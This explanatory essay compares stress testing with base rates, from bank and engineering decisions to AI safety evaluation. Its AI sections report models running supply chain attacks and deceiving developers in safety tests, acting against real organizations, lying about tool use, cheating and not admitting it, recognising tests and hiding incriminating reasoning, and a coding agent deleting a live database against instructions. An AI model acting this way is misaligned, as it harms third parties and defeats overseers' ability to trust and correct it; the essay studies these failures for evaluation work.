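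A bad guess would take a long time to correct from experience, because a scenario with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 40% chance of not happening in 30 years.

Rebonato (2010), in *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis*, tries to make the probabilities easier to supply. *Coherent Stress Testing* (Yee, 2010), a review of Rebonato's book of the same name, explains the method. A risk manager estimates the probabilities of perhaps a dozen events to within an order of magnitude, along with the probabilities of some events if others occur. Twelve events can combine in 4,096 ways, but these few estimates limit how likely each combination can be.

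Suppose the manager estimates a 5% chance of a housing crash and a 2% chance of a stock market crash. The chance of both is then between zero and 2%. If the manager also estimates a 30% chance of a stock market crash given a housing crash, the chance of both is 1.5%, and the chance of a housing crash given a stock market crash is 75%. A manager who had put that last figure at 20% would have to revise at least one estimate.

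People find some of these estimates much easier than others. In his slides *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (2015), Rebonato observes that you would struggle to estimate your chance of ending up in hospital tomorrow, but could guess 40% to 60% if you knew that a car was going to hit you. He wants estimates just good enough to answer "Should we worry?" and suggests varying them to see which ones matter. He says that only a handful do in a realistic model.

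Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, apply the idea to investment, using historical frequencies for normal markets and subjective probabilities for exceptional events. Georgescu and Sales, in *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*, use the example of insurance to show how to link a stress scenario to a statistical capital requirement.

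Stating a probability is also useful in practice because readers may otherwise invent one. The creators of published climate scenarios deliberately gave no probabilities. Rebonato (2024), in *Investor climate scenarios need to be probability-aware*, writes that investors have often treated the scenarios as equally likely, or assumed that the plausible results lie between the two extreme ones.

### Deciding by the worst case

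Some decision rules don't weigh outcomes by likelihood. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) developed the theory of "minimax" decisions, which make the largest possible expected loss as small as possible. He thought this generally reasonable when the decision maker has no prior probabilities.

Suppose an engineer must choose between two designs. Design A loses 1 in ordinary conditions and 50 in a severe scenario, while design B loses 2 and 20. Under the minimax rule, the engineer chooses B because its worst loss is smaller. The engineer has used stress results to decide without assigning the scenario a probability, which Berkowitz's conclusion rules out.

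But the decision may be bad. If there is also a design C that loses 19 whatever happens, the minimax engineer chooses it, although it loses 17 more than B in ordinary conditions and saves only 1 in the scenario. C has a lower expected loss than B only if the scenario's probability is above 17/18, or about 94%. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* also warns that the principle doesn't always lead to a reasonable conclusion.

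Wald found that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax decision is also the best one for somebody who holds the "least favourable" prior, the set of probabilities that makes the expected loss of the best available decision as high as possible. With only A and B to choose from, that prior makes the scenario certain, so an engineer who uses minimax acts as if the scenario were certain, even if they don't believe it is.

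Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) develops a less extreme rule for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. The decision maker finds each option's lowest expected value across that range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use their rule to explain why people often prefer known odds when betting on coloured balls. Suppose a bet pays $100 if you draw a red ball. If half the balls are red, the expected winnings are $50. If you know nothing about the mixture, there may be no red balls, so the lowest expected winnings are $0. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to this kind of uncertainty, behaves as if following their rule.

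The next table applies the rule to designs A and B.

| Range for the scenario's probability | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | 1.2 to 2.0 | 2.1 to 2.4 | A |
| 1% to 10% | 1.5 to 5.9 | 2.2 to 3.8 | B |
| 5% to 10% | 3.5 to 5.9 | 2.9 to 3.8 | B |

In the top row, A is better at every probability in the range, and in the bottom row, B is. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice "objectively rational". In the middle row, B is better only if we compare the worst expected losses, and the paper calls choosing it on that basis "subjectively rational". In either case, a rough range of probabilities is enough to weigh the loss.

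A more radical reply is that some events are too uncertain for even a range of probabilities. Nobody has a record of a euro breakup, and a number somebody made up in a meeting may look like a measurement once it appears in a report. Rebonato accepts that the past offers little guidance here, but says subjective probabilities have the advantage of not depending on past data. The objection is a good reason to label guesses as guesses, but a bank must still decide whether to hold capital against a breakup, and it can't justify either choice without judging how likely a breakup is.

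Worst-case rules also depend on which scenarios somebody has listed. Suppose a colleague adds a scenario in which A loses 10 and B loses 60. B now has the larger worst loss, so the minimax engineer switches to A, however far-fetched the new scenario is. Leaving it out as too unlikely would be a judgement about probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the same weakness, since widening the range in the top row to include 10% would change the choice from A to B. Berkowitz is therefore right that likelihood enters the decision somewhere, but that doesn't mean every scenario needs its own precise probability.

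### Finding the break-even probability

The engineer can instead ask how likely the scenario would have to be to change the decision. If its probability is p, design A's expected loss is 1 + 49p and design B's is 2 + 18p. The two are equal when p is 1/31, or about 3.2%. In general:

Break-even probability = extra loss in ordinary conditions / (extra loss in ordinary conditions + saving in the scenario)

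For B compared with A, this is 1 / (1 + 30), or about 3.2%. A has the lower expected loss if the probability is below that, and B if it is above, so the engineer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 3.2%.

The probability must cover the same period as the losses. If the losses are totals over a 20-year service life, a 3.2% chance corresponds to an event that happens about once in 600 years. An engineer who knows that such events happen about once a century can choose B without estimating their frequency more precisely.

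The engineer can also use the threshold to plan how much evidence to collect. If the scenario never occurred during the full service lives of 92 similar, independent installations, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that its probability per service life was below 3.2%, and choose A.

If the probability is too close to the 3.2% threshold to tell which side it is on, a wrong choice adds little to the expected loss. At 4%, choosing A instead of B adds only 0.24. At 20%, the same mistake adds 5.2, but a probability that high is also easier to distinguish from the threshold.

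The break-even probability is only as accurate as the loss estimates used to calculate it. If A would actually lose 100 in the scenario, the threshold falls to 1/81, or about 1.2%. It also falls to 1/81 if A would lose 50 but that loss would bankrupt the owner, who considers it as bad as losing 100.

### Reverse stress testing

Reverse stress testing also considers probability late in the process. The tester first chooses a failure, such as a loss that would ruin the bank, then searches for conditions that would cause it and judges how likely they are. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes this as working from loss to scenario. Rebonato writes that regulators encouraged the practice after the 2008 crisis. He says its unstated assumption is that an experienced practitioner who sees the market move required for an unacceptable loss can tell how plausible that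 move is.

Usually, many combinations of conditions could cause the same loss. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) follows earlier work in choosing the most likely combination that causes a loss above the threshold.

Suppose a bank's loss depends on two independent economic factors, a and b, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The loss is 3a + 4b, and the bank fails if the loss reaches 15. If both factors follow normal distributions, the bank is most likely to fail with a at 1.8 and b at 2.4. It would also fail if a reached 5 while b stayed at its average, but under this model that combination is about 3,000 times less likely.

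The bank could also fail in less likely scenarios, so the probability of the most likely one is not the bank's probability of failure. In this model, the chance that the loss reaches 15 by any route is about 0.13% if the factors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the chance is about 0.7%, five times as high. Rebonato believes that the way asset prices move together changes radically in a crisis, so a correlation estimated in calm years may give the wrong probability.

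Most of these methods were developed for trading portfolios, according to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026). They are harder to apply to wars or climate change, because practitioners have no comparable experience for judging which scenarios are plausible. For climate risk, Rebonato concludes that the tester must search for the most likely route to the loss, which reintroduces probabilities "via the back door".

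In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026) reports that 110 banks each had to design a plausible scenario that would lower their common equity tier 1 ratio by three percentage points. An ordinary test measures how far the ratio falls when all banks face the same scenario. The ECB fixed the fall in advance and was more interested in how well banks could analyse the effects of geopolitical risk on their business. It found that most banks' simulations meaningfully translated economic scenarios into risks.

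Such a test could still help a supervisor compare banks. A bank that would lose three points in a trade dispute is more fragile than one that would lose them only in a major war. But each bank chose its own scenario, so a bank that described a war might have overlooked a trade dispute that would do the same damage. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. A tester who starts from the failure may still miss some of the ways to reach it.

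A market price for insurance against geopolitical losses would give supervisors an outside check on how seriously to take these scenarios. Grünbichler (2026) argues in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could set that price, and that no such market exists.

Judging scenarios one at a time can also make a failure look less likely than it is. Suppose a reverse stress test of design A finds ten separate ways to lose 50, each with a probability of 0.5%. A manager might dismiss each one as too unlikely to matter. But if no two can happen together, the chance of losing 50 is 5%. Assuming design B would lose only 20 in each case, that is above the 3.2% at which B becomes the better choice.

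## Worst-case tests and typical rates in AI evaluation

An engineer who has found ten ways a design can fail still needs some idea of how often each would happen. AI developers need the same information about failures that testers provoke on purpose. In AI evaluation, stress tests are worst-case tests, in which testers use prompts, settings or extra training to make a model misbehave. Base rates are the typical rates of failure, such as the number of bad answers per 100,000 in ordinary use.

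OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, gives the model's error rates on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly. It warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning typical real use.

Some worst-case tests measure only what a model can do when told to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had given them that goal and disabled their safeguards, and nobody was defending the network while they worked. The test therefore measured the models' capability but not their propensity, which is how they tend to behave when nobody has asked for an attack.

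### An attack rate with the safeguards off

In September 2026, AISI published a propensity test that gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise in a simulated environment and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

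AISI measured the 29.2% rate without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this activity in the released product. Few customers are likely to give Astra a task like this one, and AISI didn't estimate how many do. For both reasons, the rate is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack somebody. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

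In a similar earlier incident on the live internet, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair objection to treating 10 in 122 as a typical rate, but the agents still took those actions.

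### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method for estimating typical rates of misbehaviour before a model's release. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model, the grader, then checks every answer against a fixed list of misbehaviours, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

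The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and made forecasts for the last three. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about tool use. For nine of them, Williams and colleagues could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because they had led models to misbehave.

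The next table shows five of the nine categories. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-5.2 and then for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Simulated rate per 100,000 answers | Actual rate per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
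| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 19% of the challenging harassment prompts, about 340 times its failure rate of 0.056% in ordinary answers. The two measurements can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the prompts about violent wrongdoing, while its failure rate in ordinary answers fell by more than a third. Neither model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, even though the failure rate in ordinary answers rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

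Across the three releases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where the prompts never produced an unsafe answer. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was correct in eight and the prompts in nine, which is not much better than chance.

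A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the 92% figure overstates how much the developer could trust a forecast. The developer could instead look at the cases where the simulation predicts a change that large. By the paper's rounded figures, there were 12 such cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 10.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues found that forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. A forecast that assumes no change also captures those differences, so beating it is a harder test.

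For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat.

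A few categories dominate the average. The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very well. GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the actual 207. It did badly on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

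To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were real, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the one that serves real users, and say they have since fixed it.

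The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. In six of nine categories, the simulation estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and doesn't present it as confirmatory.

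### What the simulation leaves out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and all use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding tool, Codex. A forecast for ordinary chats may be of little use for predicting how an agent that a company builds on the same model will behave.

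Even in ordinary chats, the typical rate changes over time. For the median category, it varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Recent conversations are therefore likely to give better forecasts than old ones.

Grader errors are harder to notice because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "actual" rate. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is 5 per 100,000, and the grader catches every case but also flags 10 acceptable answers in every 100,000. The forecast and the later measurement will agree at about 15 per 100,000, which is three times the true rate.

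A grader can also miss misbehaviour. For many categories, it relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, to tell a lie from a mistake. In a study of cheating in its cyber tests, AISI found that the cheating often wasn't mentioned in the models' reasoning, and that asking the models about it didn't reliably reveal it.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons.

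A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore consider traditional evaluations "crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks". They also suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. This method can't reveal a failure that arises only when a new model gains abilities its predecessor lacked.

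### Safer in typical work, worse under stress

Simulating an agent is harder because it edits files and sends requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to imitate those systems' responses. They gave this second model the original records, the relevant code and read-only access to some services. A judge model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have those aids, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

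OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of its employees' coding tasks. In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour (about 0.06%) and Sol received 73 (about 0.13%), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra therefore looks about twice as safe as Sol in typical work, although it completed attacks more than four times as often in AISI's test.

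Both results can be right. Suppose, to simplify, that OpenAI's tasks included nothing like AISI's exercise, that each flag is one failed task, and that a flag and an attack are equally bad. Astra would then have the lower overall failure rate if fewer than about one task in 320 resembled the exercise, and Sol would if such tasks were more common. OpenAI's classifiers would raise this threshold by blocking attacks, while counting an attack as worse than an ordinary flag would lower it.

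*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, points out that less serious flags were almost exactly as common for Astra as for Sol. It argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without changing the tendency behind them. The flags fit that explanation but can't establish it, because a grader counts a model's behaviors without identifying their causes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

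A jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, may fail thousands of times in testing and still work once in a million attempts (Anthropic, *Forecasting rare behaviors*). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these rare successes from a much smaller sample.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that it normally refuses has some small probability, p, of producing a harmful answer. Recording one answer per query gives only a yes or a no. Jones and colleagues estimate p itself, which shows how close each query came to causing a failure. They convert it to a score:

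Score = −ln(−ln p)

The forecast depends on the queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory says that the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which structural engineers also use for yearly snow loads. The top of the distribution then follows a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

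The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extends it. Under this model, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% each have at least a 0.1% chance. As this minimum chance, p, rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, −ln p falls by 25%, from 9.2 to 6.9. Repeating that 25% fall gives the forecasts in the lower rows.

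| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Sample |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the sample. If the figure for 1,000 queries were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 would fall from 2.1% to about 0.6%.

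The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which may be high even if each query is fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, trying to get other models to reveal harmful information. Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated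 the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. In some cases, no query in the sample failed more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this failure in 75% of those cases.

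Jones and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Real attackers change their approach when a prompt fails, and the researchers didn't test the method under those conditions. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, while a popular model may receive billions a day. The queries were also attacks, so a developer can convert a forecast for 90,000 of them into a typical rate only if it knows how many such attacks real users attempt.

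*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. The method underestimates risk if the sample misses a rare kind of query that fails often, because a line fitted to ten mild queries can't reveal the missing kind.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, uses importance sampling to estimate the individual probabilities, in this case how often a model gives its rare, worst answers to a given query. This method makes harmful answers more common during the test and then corrects the estimate to account for that. According to a forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures*, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

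### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a chip or a bridge, might behave better because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the session a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% |
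| The model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The top row shows only that the model can recognize tests when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The model may not think about whether it is being tested while it takes the test. The other two rows don't count any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

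A model can look safer than it is if it recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 20% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 8.2%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognizes 80% of tests, they will measure 2.8%. The successor will appear almost three times as safe only because it recognizes more tests.

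AISI's 29.2% could instead be too high, because a model might attack more freely if it treats its environment as fake, and so its victims as not real.

This problem affects typical rates less when they come from replayed conversations, because real users wrote the messages. A simulated computer system could still give an agent clues that it is being tested. Developers can check a forecast against real conversations after release, and a large gap would suggest that something in the simulation had changed the model's behaviour. They can rarely check a worst-case result this way, because they may never see the severe condition in real use.

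Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning about evaluation awareness to its account of Astra's alignment. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This makes the lower rows of a table like the one above harder to trust for newer models. A commentator in *GPT-6 Astra*, another forum post, concludes that it is hard to be confident the model is relatively well aligned, though the post considers it much safer than Sol for practical use.

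### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. Jones and colleagues did this in a second set of experiments, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of which answer a model would choose were fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points, but they acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

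Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaire tests lack construct validity, which means they don't measure what people use them to measure. A psychologist can use a questionnaire to measure extraversion only if people who score high also behave like extraverts. Inferring an AI agent's safety from its answers requires two similar assumptions. One is that a model's answers match what it does once software gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. The other is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the other situations it will meet.

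They doubt the first assumption in particular, because an agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its possible actions, its interactions with the world and its internal processing. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A working agent would find the news in an email about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to recognize that the email was about itself and think of copying itself unprompted. Because the questionnaire includes both the news and the idea, the model's answer could overstate the danger. The answer could also understate the danger, since a model may refuse a misdeed when it is described openly but commit it in small steps during a long task.

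The objection applies to both worst-case tests and typical rates. A developer could ask a million representative questions and estimate precisely how often the model gives a bad answer, but still not know how often the agent does anything bad. AISI's finding that models don't reliably admit to cheating is another reason to doubt that a model's answers predict its actions, though admitting to a past action isn't the same as predicting a future one.

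The argument is much weaker for chatbots. If the harm is a hateful message or dangerous instructions, the text is the harmful act, so testers who prompt for it observe the behaviour directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also accept that questionnaires can measure other things, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. They call it an open empirical question whether answers predict what agents do. Researchers could test this by presenting the same model with many situations, each repeated many times both as a question and as a task, and comparing its answers with its actions.

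## Which practices AI evaluation could borrow

One way to check a safety test is to compare a model's answers with its actions. Bank supervisors, engineers and drug researchers have developed other ways, and AI evaluators could copy seven of their practices, from reporting stress results and base rates separately to making sure the test itself does no harm.

### A report with two figures

Separate reporting means giving each failure rate with its test conditions and number of trials. Suppose a company is about to release Model K, an office assistant that can read and send a customer's files. It fails if it sends a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

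| | Under pressure | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | An unauthorized person claims to be a senior manager with an urgent deadline, and asks up to five times | Replays of randomly chosen conversations from the past month |
| Trials | 600 (30 scenarios, 20 runs of each) | 200,000 conversations |
| Failures | 84 | 24 |
| Failure rate | 14% | 12 per 100,000 |
| 95% interval | 8% to 23% | 8 to 18 per 100,000 |
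| Decision | Whether an employee must approve each confidential file before Model K sends it | Whether the expected number of leaks is acceptable |

The company decided in advance to require approval if the rate under pressure exceeded 5%. The whole interval for that rate is above 5%, so the company adds the approval step. Without that step, 10 million conversations a month would produce about 1,200 leaks at the ordinary rate, with an interval from about 770 to 1,790. Both tests measured the assistant before the change, so the company has to run them again.

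Together, the figures also imply that the pressure arises in at most about 86 of every 100,000 conversations, because if it were more common, it would cause more than 12 failures by itself.

OpenAI already labels its error rates on difficult conversations as unrepresentative, and Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards also include forecasts of error rates in ordinary use. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

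### How hard to push

If evaluators publish a rule for a test's severity in advance, they can't choose the severity after seeing the results. The Federal Reserve has such a rule for unemployment in its bank stress test scenarios. For an AI model, the rule could set the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and budget, and which safeguards stay on.

These choices can determine the result. If each attempt to trick Model K had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 14% in five attempts and 78% in 50. The company might justify stopping at five by showing that only 1% of real users try more than five times.

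Some evaluators already apply the same pressure to many models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. Using the same scenarios makes the models comparable, but it doesn't explain the choice of pressure level.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardized protocols, and that leading developers tie release decisions to capability thresholds. These thresholds define which results a developer should act on, but don't by themselves specify how hard testers must try to produce them.

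Publishing the rule has a drawback, as in the dispute over the Federal Reserve's models, because developers can train a model to do well on a test they know. Evaluators could publish the rule and keep the prompts secret. Dave and colleagues explored secrecy in a simulation with AI models playing developers, regulators and funders. Keeping test items and their weights private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They treat this result as a hypothesis to investigate, not as evidence about the real market.

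### Known failures and missing coverage

Heart-rhythm researchers give some volunteers moxifloxacin to show that their study can detect an effect. An AI evaluator could likewise train a copy of a model to misbehave occasionally and see whether the graders catch it. Suppose they catch only 40 of 100 planted failures. If they then flag nothing in 1,000 sessions with the real model, the usual upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate rises to about 0.75% (0.3% divided by the 40% catch rate).

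Williams and colleagues came close to such a control when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, which they already knew had introduced calculator hacking. The audit would have found the hacking, but they call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it involves one fairly common behaviour. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so evaluators would need to plant failures about as rare and subtle as those they hope to rule out.

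Graders can't catch a failure that the test never provokes, a problem that proof tests of valves share. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 public records of incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, and the cases cover only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, the parts of a system where trouble can enter. An agent could pass every case and still cause a failure like the 92 in the registry that involved no attacker. In one of these, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

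Evaluators can estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimator, published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of sessions. If six kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary 95% bound, a developer who recalculates after every session and stops testing at the first good value will be wrong more than 5% of the time. On records of real coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than the versions of Good-Turing tested in the paper.

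The basic method assumes independent sessions drawn from a fixed pattern of use, although an extension allows for testing on a different mixture of tasks. The developer must also decide which failures count as the same kind. Treating a deleted database and a deleted backup as one kind could lower the bound without making the agent safer. A new kind of spelling mistake also counts as much toward the bound as a new kind of disaster, so evaluators would still have to look for severe failures separately.

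### From stress results to rates

Engineers use an acceleration factor to convert the result of a harsh test into a failure rate in normal use. Williams and colleagues tried a statistical equivalent for GPT-5.4. For each category of harmful content, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' failures on challenging prompts to their actual failure rates. They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast of its actual failure rate.

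The converted stress results came closer than the simulated deployment in three of the five categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in none of the four categories where it changed more.

An even simpler conversion shows why success in one category is a poor guide to another. It assumes that the ordinary failure rate rises in proportion to the failure rate on challenging prompts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, harassment failures on challenging prompts rose from 19% to 21%. Applying the same increase to GPT-5.2's ordinary rate of 56.0 per 100,000 gives a forecast of 61.9, close to the actual 63.4. For help with violent wrongdoing, the same calculation gives 34.4, more than twice the actual 15.9. No such formula could have predicted the rise in the ordinary failure rate for extremism, because the challenging prompts in that category never produced a failure.

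A developer could publish its formula before a release, test it on models not used to fit it, and stop using it where it fails. Frequent releases make such checks possible. But Williams and colleagues had only three earlier models to fit, and a new model may change the relationship.

### Counting failures after release

OpenAI can check its forecasts against real conversations after a release, as its *Deployment Simulation* explains, but outsiders have to rely on public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well that works in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* by running OpenAI's models on about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. These older chats contain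 little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no forecast included, but they seldom come with usage figures. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites 233 reports in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. If AI use grew by more than 56% over the same period, reported incidents per use fell.

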